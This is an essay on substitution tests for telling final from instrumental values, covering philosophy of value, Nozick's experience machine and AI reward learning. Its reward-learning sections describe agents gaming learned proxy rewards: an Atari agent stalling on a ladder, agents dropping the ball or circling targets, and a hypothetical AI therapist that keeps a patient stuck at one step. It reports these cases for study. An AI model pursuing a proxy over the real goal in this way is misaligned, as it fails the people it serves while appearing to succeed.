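# Telling final from instrumental human values by offering substitutes

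## What a substitution test is meant to show

People value some things for their own sake (final value) and others only for what they bring about (instrumental value). Pleasure is the usual example of a final good, and money of an instrumental one. A substitution test is a way to find out which kind of value a person gives something. The tester offers her a replacement that brings about the same further results by other means and sees whether she takes it.

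Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a small example of why anyone would need such a test. An AI assistant learns what a woman named Alice likes by observing her choices. Faced with ice cream and vegetables, Alice takes the vegetables. Perhaps she does not care for sweet food and enjoys vegetables more. Or perhaps she is looking after her health and believes vegetables are better for it, in which case she may dislike the taste and eat them anyway. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the help she needs is different. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream and is eating for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that guesses wrong could go on serving her a dish she can't stand, and every plate she finished would look like confirmation. (Dinner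 is a mild case; the same researchers prove that in some environments even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst possible result.)

### Means and ends

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference between final and instrumental values with a deliberately oversimplified model in which someone's sister has pneumonia. Her living has a utility of 1 and her dying a utility of 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin itself has no utility in the model, and the sibling wants to give it only because they believe it makes her more likely to survive. If they came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would no longer want to give it, but they would want her to live as much as before.

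People often want one thing because they believe it will get them another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to that bar. Not every desire can arise this way, or the chain would go on forever or loop back on itself. So people must want some things for their own sake, and those things are their ends.

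AI researchers usually write "terminal" where philosophers write "final", and psychologists often write "ultimate". The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* defines the term as an ultimate goal or end in itself, which is what "final" means here. However, the items on psychologist Milton Rokeach's well-known list of "terminal values" may not be final in this sense. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) points out that a person may want any of them as a means. For example, someone might want a world at peace only in order to be safe.

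A person can value the same thing both finally and instrumentally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. If a pill guaranteed him good sleep, he would no longer need the child to do well for that purpose, but he would still care how the child was doing. So the useful question about Alice is whether she gives the vegetables *any* final value, even if she also cares about her health.

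Asking a person what she ultimately values may not work, because she might not know. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview of experiments on why people help one another, says that people often do not know their ultimate goals or will not reveal them, especially when a flattering answer is available. Yudkowsky is a little more hopeful. He thinks that questions of the form "would you do X if Y?" can often reveal where a value came from, though he warns that misleading dilemmas make the work error-prone. A deeper worry is that nobody knows whether humans have a set of terminal values clearly separate from their instrumental ones, a question the Alignment Forum's definition leaves open. A substitution test assumes that there is a definite answer, at least for the thing on offer.

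### The inference and its gaps

Call the thing a person has now M, and the end it serves E. A functional substitute, S, is something that brings about the same further results as M by other means. For Alice, M is the vegetables, E is her health, and S might be a tasteless capsule that does for her body whatever vegetables do. The argument then goes:

1. If she wants M only for E, and S brings about E equally well at equal cost, she should be indifferent between M and S.
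2. She is not indifferent: she turns S down and keeps M.
3. So she wants M for something besides E.

The argument is valid, but getting from step 3 to final value takes more premises. "Something besides E" could be the vegetables themselves, some other end that nobody thought to mention, or neither. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007) describes Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He would presumably refuse an identical ring as a substitute. Yet on Langton's account he values the ring neither for its own sake nor just for its effects, though it may well remind him of his wife.

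Step 2 is also harder to establish than it looks. A person who doesn't care which of two things she gets still has to pick one, and she may pick whatever is already in front of her, so a single refusal of an exactly equal substitute proves very little. Making S slightly better or less expensive addresses this, because anyone who wants M only as a means then has a reason to switch. Batson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a business executive supports new bicycle paths to improve his or her public image and is likely to lose interest once a less expensive way of improving it comes along. If the executive kept campaigning for the paths anyway, public image could not be the only reason.

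A rough sum shows what else a refusal might contain. Suppose that S really does cost the same as M. Then

preference for M over S = F + O + D + B

where F is how much more final value she gives to M than to S, O is how much better M serves her other ends, D is what she expects to lose because she doubts that S works, and B is any extra pull that M has merely because it is the present option. A refusal shows, at most, that the total is above zero. The substitution test reads it as showing that F is above zero *and* that the final value lies in M, and this follows only if O, D and B are all nil and she has no dislike of S in itself. (A dislike of S raises F just as effectively as a love of M.)

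This can go wrong with ordinary numbers. Suppose Alice's health is worth 10 units to her, and she is certain that vegetables will deliver it but gives the capsule an 80 percent chance. D is then 10 − 8, or 2. She will refuse the capsule, even with a bonus worth 1 unit, even though she doesn't value vegetables for their own sake.

In Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), the futurist Greg Stock predicts pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing will not be able to compete. Yudkowsky replies that he would never take them, and concludes that he values actual discovery as well as the joy of it. This is an informal substitution test, closely related to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they want while they float in a tank. Two readers who commented on the essay had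 other reasons to hesitate. One doubted that such a pill was possible, because the mind would look for the accomplishment and find nothing. Another would normally refuse it because using chemicals to change one's thoughts seemed like a small suicide. The first reader has a large D and the second dislikes S, so neither refusal by itself is evidence of a love of science.

The assumption that every end has been counted is probably the hardest to meet, as the experiments on helping show. Someone who feels for a person in distress and helps may want to relieve that person's suffering, or she may want to stop feeling upset herself. In-Mind compares one act with two possible goals to "one equation with two unknowns". So the experimenters varied how easily participants could get away from the sight of the suffering. For someone who only wants to feel better, leaving is a functional substitute for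 helping, and it is easier. Participants who felt little empathy helped less when escape was easy, while those who felt a lot of empathy still helped at a high rate. More than half a dozen experiments followed this logic, with consistent results.

That is good evidence that relief from distress was not the whole aim of the high-empathy group, provided they expected leaving to bring relief. Someone who expects the scene to keep troubling her after she leaves has not been offered a real substitute. But the result counts against only one possible motive. People also help to avoid guilt and shame, to win praise, or to think well of themselves, and leaving early achieves none of these. Psychologists had to design further experiments for each of these possibilities, more than 30 in all, even though they were studying only one kind of behavior and a handful of rival motives.

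Accepting a substitute does not prove that someone valued the original only as a means. If the assistant offers Alice a healthy ice cream instead of the capsule and she takes it, she may still like vegetables for their own sake and simply like ice cream more. Acceptance is also hard to interpret when someone has what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a realizer desire. Suppose a man wants to be civil, so he holds back from yelling at a drunk outside his window. His restraint is itself a way of being civil, not a means of producing civility later. He might happily accept some other way of being civil, but that would not show that civility was only a means for him.

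| Response | What it could mean | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts S | She wanted M only as a means | She was eating for her health |
| Accepts S | She gives M final value, but S or the sweetener outweighs it | She likes vegetables, and likes ice cream more |
| Accepts S | M and S are two instances of one thing she values | She values eating plants, and any plant will do |
| Refuses S | She gives M final value | She enjoys vegetables |
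| Refuses S | M serves another end that S does not | Vegetables fill her up |
| Refuses S | She doubts that S works | She distrusts the capsule |
| Refuses S | She dislikes S in itself | She hates swallowing capsules |
| Refuses S | M has extra pull as the present option | Vegetables are what she always has |
| Refuses S | M has a history or relation that S lacks | Her father grew these vegetables |

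Better test design can rule out some of these explanations for a refusal. A tester can demonstrate that the capsule works, or make it easier to swallow. Three explanations are harder to rule out, and most of the dispute is about them. The first is that a person who refuses a good substitute gives the original final value. The second is that she has status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for an option because it is the present state of affairs. The third is that she sees a value in the original that depends on its history or its relation to someone, which no substitute could share however well it worked.

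### Valuing a thing and its being valuable

If Alice still refuses the substitute after every gap has been closed, the tester has learned that she values vegetables for their own sake. No number of refusals can show whether vegetables are worth valuing that way without a further premise linking what people want to what is good.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made a version of this point in 1983, when she distinguished how people value things, as ends or as means, from how things have their value, in themselves or from some other source. Langton, who amends the scheme, shows how widely the two can differ. A miser values money for its own sake, although money has only instrumental value. A philistine owns a Picasso and values it only as a way to impress his friends. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear, on Langton's telling, has no value at all. A substitution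 test would correctly show that the miser values money for its own sake.

Much of the philosophical literature is about what is good rather than what particular people value, and its terms can mislead readers who come from AI. "Intrinsic value" there often just means final value. In the stricter sense that Korsgaard prefers, it means value that depends only on a thing's internal, non-relational properties. A thing can have final value without being intrinsically valuable in this stricter sense, and philosophers call such value extrinsic final value. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be good for its own sake because of that use. G. E. Moore proposed a thought experiment that looks rather like a substitution test. He advised his readers to imagine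 a thing existing in absolute isolation and judge whether its existence would be good. His method removes the thing's consequences, whereas a substitution test keeps them and replaces the thing that produces them. Moore also wanted to know what is good, not what a particular person cares about.

An AI system trying to learn human values needs to find out what people value. An assistant tidying the child's room, for example, has to learn that no other bear will do, and it can learn this without a theory of what teddy bears are worth. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's preferences from observed behavior, also aims to learn what people value. These methods assume that the person acts more or less optimally, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call a big limitation when the person is still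 learning how to get what she wants. If Alice eats vegetables for a health benefit that they don't have, her choices are still evidence that she values health, but only for an observer who can distinguish her goal from her belief about how to reach it.

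## How reward learning confuses means with ends

In reward learning, an AI system estimates from a person's choices how much she cares about each outcome, then learns to bring about the outcomes with the highest estimates. The most common form of reward learning is poor at separating people's goals from their beliefs about how to reach them. The difference between reward and value, which are easy to confuse, explains why.

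A reward function gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is in itself. A value function gives each state a number for the total reward expected from that state and whatever follows it. In a chess example from Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), a win has a reward of 1, a loss −1, and every other position 0. A position in which a player has just captured the opposing queen therefore has a reward of 0, but its value is high because she will probably win. If Alice eats vegetables purely for her health, a plate of them likewise has high value but zero reward, or negative reward if she hates the taste. Reward is the mathematical counterpart of final value, while the value function adds final and instrumental value together.

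In symbols, r(s) is the reward of state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and r̄ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn. The value function is then

V(s) = expected sum of (reward − r̄) over every step from s onward, under the best policy

Subtracting the average keeps the sum from growing without limit. Only differences in V matter. If V is 5 higher in one state than in another, starting there yields 5 more units of reward in the long run.

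### Judging a clip by where it leads

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it practical to train modern neural networks on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each clip one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. A neural network then looked for a reward function that would explain their picks. Its estimate, r̂, is the proxy reward. To get from picks to rewards, the researchers had to assume something about how people choose, and they assumed this:

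probability of preferring clip A to clip B = σ(total r̂ in A − total r̂ in B)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that maps a difference of zero to a probability of one half, and a large positive difference to a probability close to one. The formula does not include anything that happens after a clip ends.

People don't seem to judge clips only by the reward within them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The standard formula favors the first clip because the scrape reduces the reward and the coming crash has not reduced it yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will favor the second, and they are probably right.

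They also collected real preferences in a grid-based game and tried a different formula, which scores a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible play. In a game without chance events, like theirs, this works out as

regret = V(start) − (total r in the clip + V(end))

so a clip scores well if it ends somewhere promising. The regret formula predicted people's choices better than the standard one.

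Where a clip seems to lead also depends on what the viewer believes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly, with each step costing 1. One clip lasts a single step and heads for the left edge. The other lasts two steps, so it costs twice as much. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will pick the longer clip, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will pick the shorter one. They want exactly the same thing. (Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score each clip by its reward plus the viewer's own estimate of what will follow, and to learn the two parts separately.)

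Telling people to ignore the future may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they witnessed in the clip, but in the racing game Enduro the contractors still tended to reward any progress toward passing another car. Training can work, at least for a while. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to follow either the standard formula or the regret formula, and the training brought their choices close to the formula they were taught. But when people had to apply the training to a new game, they no longer conformed to one of the two formulas, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had an effect in some settings but not in others.

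None of this is obviously harmful. In Enduro, random driving seldom gets past another car, so an agent rewarded only for passing has little to learn from. The contractors tended to reward progress, which gave the agent more to learn from, and it did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's real score. One might hope that rewarding the means generally just nudges a system toward doing the task the way a person would.

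### How a small confusion can produce the worst result

Marklund and colleagues tested that hope by defining the confusion precisely and then looking for an environment where it does damage. A proxy conflates reward with value if, for some β greater than 0 and at most 1,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

The constants c (which must be positive) and k only stretch and shift the scale, so they don't change which policy is best. The important parameter is β, the degree of conflation. A β near 0 means the proxy is almost the true reward, and a β of 1 means the system has mistaken the value function for the reward function. The definition assumes that r and V are not just rescaled copies of each other.

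Their environment has only three states. In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave this state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, so it usually waits a long time. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M (unrelated to the earlier M for Alice's vegetables). After one step at the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state.

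For example, an assistant might plan a climber's days. She waits in a village for clear weather, which comes one day in a hundred (ε = 1/100). The climb takes a day, and she dislikes it. She then spends a day at the summit, which is worth 20 to her, and returns to the village.

If the assistant always moves her on, an average cycle lasts 102 days, with 100 in the village, one on the slope and one at the summit. The cycle earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19, so her true average is 19/102, or about 0.19 a day, which is the most any policy can achieve.

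Suppose the assistant's proxy has the correct rewards for the village and the summit but gives the slope a reward of 1. Moving on then appears to earn (0 + 1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 a day, while staying on the slope appears to earn 1 a day. So the assistant takes her to the slope and keeps her there forever, at a true average of −1 a day. No policy could have a lower true average, because no state has a lower reward than the slope.

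| State | In the climbing story | Reward r | Value V (village set to 0) | Proxy r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | Waiting in the village | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | On the slope | −1 | 18.63 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | At the summit | 20 | 19.81 | 20 |

Once she is on the slope, the long wait is over and the summit is a day away, so the slope's value, 18.63 in the value column, is nearly as high as the summit's. Mixing even a little of that value into the slope's reward of −1 makes the reward positive. A proxy of 1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and the assistant already prefers the slope once β passes about 0.06. As a rule of thumb, when M is large and ε is small, the switch comes when β exceeds roughly ε + 1/M, which here is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06.

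Under Theorem 1, the general result for this environment, any minimum degree of conflation can do harm, however slight it is. If M is large enough and ε small enough for that degree, every policy that is best according to the proxy has a true average of −1. In a fixed environment, though, conflation below some threshold leaves the best policy unchanged. That threshold depends on how rare and how good the terminal goal is, and in the climber's case it is about 6 percent.

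Theorem 2 shows how the confusion can arise. Suppose people choose between clips by adding the reward inside each clip to the value of the state where it ends, but the learning system assumes that they count only reward. Suppose also that the system has unlimited data, that the two clips in each pair start from the same state and last a single step, and that the comparisons link all the states together. Then the learned proxy is the value function V plus a constant, so β is 1. This is because the reward of the shared starting state cancels out, leaving only the difference in V between the two end states to explain the choice. The system has no term for V, so it records that difference as reward.

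Theorem 3 combines the first two results. If a system learns in this way in the three-state environment, its best policy has a true average of −1 for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε at 1/100, that threshold is only about 1.01, so the summit no longer has to be especially good. The climber's assistant would believe that staying on the slope earned 18.63 a day and moving on about 0.38. Marklund and colleagues add that longer clips would produce a blend of reward and value, as in Theorem 1, instead of the pure value function.

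Some forward-looking quantities are less dangerous than this when a system mistakes them for reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a system that instead learns each action's advantage, which is how the action compares with the best one available. The best action always has an advantage of 0. Staying on the slope has an advantage of about −1.19 a day, so an assistant that mistook advantage for reward would keep the climber moving. Marklund and colleagues point out that using an exact advantage function as reward leaves the best policies unchanged, though agents trained on approximate ones did poorly in experiments.

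### Cases in games and therapy

The best-known example of an agent stuck at an instrumental goal comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward functions learned in successful training runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents found loopholes, and their proxy reward rose sharply while their real scores collapsed. One was Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows a high proxy reward as the agent climbs the ladder, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign that the proxy had conflated reward with value. This closely matches the three-state environment, since the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely but can finish the level only once.

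However, this may not come from human foresight in the data. Most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. The frozen reward functions came from the best of several runs, and Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human raters, so the ladder agent very probably learned from the program's labels. They suggest that the reward function had learned only roughly when points arrive, which an agent can exploit. Evidently a system can come to reward the step before the prize even when nobody choosing between clips is thinking ahead, and training people to judge clips differently would not fix that.

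The same experiments contain clearer cases with human raters. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater penalized dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Hitting the ball and staying alive both help a player win, but the system learned to pursue them as ends.

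For decades, engineers who write reward functions by hand have made the mistake of rewarding a means as if it were the end. Marklund and colleagues recall a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it indefinitely. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap.

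In a higher-stakes example, Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often treat the disorder by exposing a patient to a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as washing her hands, and asking her to hold off, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose a system learns its reward function from people's choices between session transcripts. These people will rightly prefer a session in which the patient manages her first minute, because it is a step toward recovery. The learned function may then reward the minute itself. Since a cured patient stops coming and produces no more reward, the policy with the highest total reward might be to get her through one minute again and again without ever asking her to hold off longer. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning company would notice this and fix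 it, but they worry that the system would then learn to reward some other intermediate step that needs its own fix.

That example is hypothetical, and the theorems do not show that it would happen. Theorem 1 covers one environment with three states. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in unrewarding but promising states, but they leave a general proof to future work. They say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. Confusion that meets the definition is enough to produce the bad result in their environment. Looser kinds could produce it too, but nobody has yet worked out how loose they can be.

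Practice also differs from the theory in ways that reduce the danger. Ibarz and colleagues saw agents persistently exploit the reward function only when it was frozen. When raters kept comparing clips during training, they could mark down a loophole soon after the agent started using it. And most training of language models on human feedback compares single responses, where, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, the competing formulas for human choice largely coincide. A model that gives one answer and stops can't linger at an intermediate step to collect reward, though an agent working through a long task might.

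### Treating an end as a means

The opposite error is to treat something a person values for its own sake as a mere means and replace it. Van Roy opens his lecture notes with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. Van Roy uses the story to illustrate badly specified goals in general, but it contains both errors. Midas treats gold as an end when it is a means, and his wish doesn't account for his daughter, whom he values for her own sake.

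Marklund and colleagues do not analyze the second error. Conflation, as they define it, gives a means undeserved credit but leaves the end with most of its own. Even at a β of 1, the summit keeps a value of 19.81 and still ranks highest.

A small change to the climbing story shows the opposite case. Suppose the climber loves the climb, so its true reward is 5, and nobody can spend more than a day on the slope. She sets off whenever the weather clears, just as she would if she disliked the climb and cared only about the summit. The assistant concludes that the slope is a means with a reward of −1. Then someone builds a cable car from the village straight to the summit, running on the same clear days. It is a functional substitute for the climb, and by the assistant's figures it is an improvement, because skipping the slope raises her average reward from 19/102 (about 0.19) to 20/101 (about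 0.20). Her true average falls from 25/102 (about 0.25) to 0.20.

This mistake is harder to notice than an agent stuck on a ladder, because the climber still reaches the summit and every result the assistant tracks is as good as before or better. She has lost something the assistant never counted. The mistake can also be harder to reverse. If an assistant throws away a child's tattered bear and buys a new one, correcting its estimate later won't bring the old bear back.

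A substitution test most needs to prevent this second error, because people usually run one to find out whether a replacement would be safe. If the tester wrongly decides that Alice values vegetables for their own sake, she misses a dinner she would like more, but a later test could correct that. If the tester wrongly decides that she doesn't, she loses the vegetables, and her medical records won't reveal the mistake because her health will be as good as ever.

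## The view that refusing a substitute reveals a final value

If the climber turns down the cable car, which would take her to the same summit with less trouble, the simplest explanation is that she values the climb for its own sake. For half a century, philosophers have drawn this kind of conclusion from one imagined substitute, Robert Nozick's experience machine.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine neuropsychologists who stimulate the brain of a person in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She would plug in for life, coming out briefly every two years to choose her next experiences from a large library. While in the tank, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them. Nozick expects her to refuse, and in surveys most people say they would.

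In his second version, from 1989, she goes in once and stays for the rest of her life. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, she forgets having chosen to enter, and a random device can add some uncertainty to her days. The permanent stay removes a reason for refusing that even a person who cared only about her experiences could give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that some people who refuse the first version say that coming out every two years would be depressing.

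Either version works as a substitution test. The original, M, is a real friendship or achievement, the end, E, is all the experiences that come with it, and the substitute, S, is the machine. The machine offers any experience she likes, not just the ones she would have had anyway, so indifference between M and S can't explain why she refuses it.

Letting everyone plug in should remove her duties to others, which are part of O (the other ends that M serves). Making the providers trustworthy should remove D (her doubt that S works). Neither change addresses B (the tendency to prefer the present option), and people who imagine that they are already on a machine are much less likely to choose reality.

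Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide", and some philosophers have taken the phrase almost literally. If wiping her memory of the choice ended one person and started another, she would get no pleasure from the machine, so even someone who wanted only pleasure should refuse it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, replies that if somebody plugged her in while she slept, there would be no memory of a choice to erase, and her new life still wouldn't seem to be the best one for her.

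### Adding to the machine

If she refuses, she wants something besides the experiences, but her refusal doesn't show what it is. Nozick suggests three possibilities. People want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has been in the tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

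He then imagines machines that would supply some of what is missing. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she remains herself. She could make herself brave and kind and then plug in. Nozick is sure that she still wouldn't, and concludes that she wants more than experience and character. A result machine makes whatever difference to the world she would have made. He gives no explicit verdict on this one, but he finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

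The experimenters who studied helping also ruled out one rival motive at a time, but they tested participants, whereas Nozick only asserts his answer with the word "surely". His confidence is reasonable for the transformation machine, since becoming brave in order to lie in a tank seems pointless. The result machine is less clear-cut. A doctor who wants a disease gone would presumably be delighted to let a machine get rid of it, while a novelist might have no use for a novel written on her behalf. This difference suggests that the doctor's work is mainly a means for her and the novelist's is not.

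After all these additions, Nozick thinks that what people want may be "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality", which no machine can do for them. The method stops working here, because if a person's end includes doing the thing herself, a tester has no functional substitute left to offer.

"In contact with reality" could still mean several things, and Nozick's original machine removes them all at once. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, imagines a shared virtual world in which people make real choices, form friendships and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that demands as much planning, skill and risk as the real one. He thinks this world would preserve much of what people miss on Nozick's machine, and he finds it hard to see why being in the real world should matter as well. Nozick had considered a version in which everyone floats in the same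 tank and shares one illusion, and thought it might be less objectionable than a private illusion but still objectionable. Someone who refuses the solitary machine but accepts Crisp's world probably cares about friends and achievements, and not much about whether the mountain is physical. A tester can't learn this by offering only the solitary machine.

### From what people want to what is good for them

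Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person for its own sake. The same argument applies to any theory on which how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside. Hedonists can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves someone's life, but they have to say it does so by giving her pleasure or leading to it later.

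The experience machine might show either that people give final value to things other than their experiences or that such things are good for them. Bramble reports that the philosopher Fred Feldman finds only the first claim in Nozick's 1974 text, where Nozick writes about what matters "to us". Bramble thinks Nozick was after the second claim, and the 1989 text supports him because Nozick writes there that a connection to actuality is important whether or not people want it.

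Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out one common way of getting to the second conclusion:

1. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would plug in.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people would not plug in.
3. So hedonism is false.

This is valid, but the first premise assumes that reasonable people want whatever is good for them. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, thinks the word "matters" hides this assumption. Saying that something matters to a person can mean that she cares about it or that her life goes better with it, and Nozick shifts from one meaning to the other. Silverstein imagines a world where tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. Smoking gives these people no enjoyment, and they turn down a cure because they no longer care about being happy. It would be odd to conclude from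 their almost universal desire that smoking makes their lives go well.

Weijers had already worked out a better version with the philosopher Vanessa Schouten. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to a machine life that would feel much better.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
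3. The best explanation of *that* is that reality is good for people for its own sake.
4. If so, hedonism is false.

This argument is stronger because it doesn't need people's wants to be infallible. Most people want to be rich, but we can explain this by what money buys, without supposing that wealth is good for its own sake. The cigarette world isn't a counterexample either, since addiction explains the craving. The argument also separates the psychology from the ethics, because someone could accept step 2, which is the ordinary inference of a substitution test, and reject step 3. But a better explanation at either step would defeat the argument, and hedonists have offered several.

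Bramble prefers a shorter argument that doesn't mention what people want. Plugging in would not be best for a person, but hedonism implies that it would be, so hedonism is false. He thinks that Nozick doesn't argue for the first premise and expects readers to find it obvious, as most do. Bramble finds it obvious too, although he defends hedonism. On this reading, asking people whether they would plug in only serves to bring the intuition to mind, and it hardly matters if some refuse because they find the tank creepy. But the argument then gives readers who lack the intuition no reason to accept the first premise.

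### Where the preference comes from

Silverstein's main rival explanation of the refusal is based on how people acquire their desires. When acting on a desire makes someone happy, the desire grows stronger, and in time she wants its object for its own sake. She might take up philosophy because she enjoys it and end up wanting to do it even when she doesn't. People come to want the truth in the same way, because deception nearly always ends in suffering. They also learn not to chase happiness directly, because, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed, people who think of nothing else tend not to find it. Deception is harmless on the experience machine, and chasing happiness works, but people still recoil from it because they formed their desires in a world where deception hurts them and chasing happiness fails. So a hedonist can say that happiness indirectly produced the refusal.

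The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Silverstein as claiming that people refuse in order to get more pleasure, and replies that the refusal is a counterexample because people who refuse are giving up pleasure. That reply would work against someone who thought people only ever want pleasure. But Silverstein grants that Nozick has shown that people care about more than their experiences, and he is explaining how that came about.

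Lin (2015) gives a better reply in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, arguing that the story wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. Even if people value what they do because valuing it helped their ancestors reproduce, the judgment that reproductive fitness is good would be no more reliable than their other judgments. Likewise, if happiness trained people to love the truth, it doesn't follow that only happiness is good for them. Bramble asks which intuitions about well-being would remain credible if conditioning discredits the intuition that reality is good, and why the one about pleasure would be among them. He also offers himself as a counterexample, because he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake but still has the intuition that it is good.

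Silverstein's story is only a mild criticism of the substitution test. A value can begin as a means and become an end, and if the test identifies it as an end now, the result is correct. But his story suggests that the result may not stay true. He says that he would go on studying philosophy for a while after it stopped making him happy, but that enough unpleasant experience would eventually end the desire. Similarly, someone who refuses a substitute today might lose the value behind her refusal after ten years in which the original brought her only misery.

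Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, is more skeptical about the refusal itself. People react to the machine before they reflect, and they can't see what produced their reactions. Telling them to disregard something also doesn't make them disregard it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some evidence for this. About a third of those who refused in a 2014 survey by Weijers seemed to reject some part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Professional philosophers do this too, and one in a later study declined because he or she could not ignore a husband and son.

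Hewitt proposes describing the machine in enough concrete detail that the irrelevant worries really would be irrelevant, and she suspects that people would then feel less negative about it. This is a fair argument for better tests, but taken any further, it would also count against hedonists, who have no clearer view of where their conviction about pleasure came from. Weijers and Nicholls, though critical of Nozick's argument, accept that ethics has to rely on intuitions about value at some stage.

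Hewitt, now Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, discussed a more intimate substitute in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*. A listener had imagined a couple who were secretly separated long ago and now each live with a robot copy of the other. Both are just as happy as before and never find out. Hewitt Rawlette said that she might choose to keep her actual spouse, but that this could be only her preference, since she couldn't see whom the swap would harm. She also said that if she had any doubt about hedonism, it was in this case, because caring for another person seemed to her to have a value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She shares some of the preference but doesn't infer a value from it, so she more or less accepts step 2 of the argument from best explanation and rejects step 3.

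### Two lives that feel the same

If so much can go wrong when people imagine choosing the machine, it may be better not to have them choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one alternative, comparing two lives, to Crisp's defense of hedonism, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006). One person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. A second person's life feels exactly the same from beginning to end, but she spends it on an experience machine. Hedonists have to say the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most readers think the first is better. Lin, who is not a hedonist, argues that this is the best way to use the machine, and that it provides some reason to reject hedonism without decisively ruling it out.

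The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the same comparison without science fiction. In his example, as Weijers (2017) retells it, two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbors were using him, and his partner was stealing from the firm. Nozick (1989) describes a similar case, in which an artist's friends praise the work but snicker behind the artist's back. He says few people would want such a life for their children, however pleasant.

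| Other reasons to prefer reality | Nozick's offer | Two lives that feel the same |
|---|---|---|
| The machine might fail | Readers must assume that it works | It did work, for a whole lifetime |
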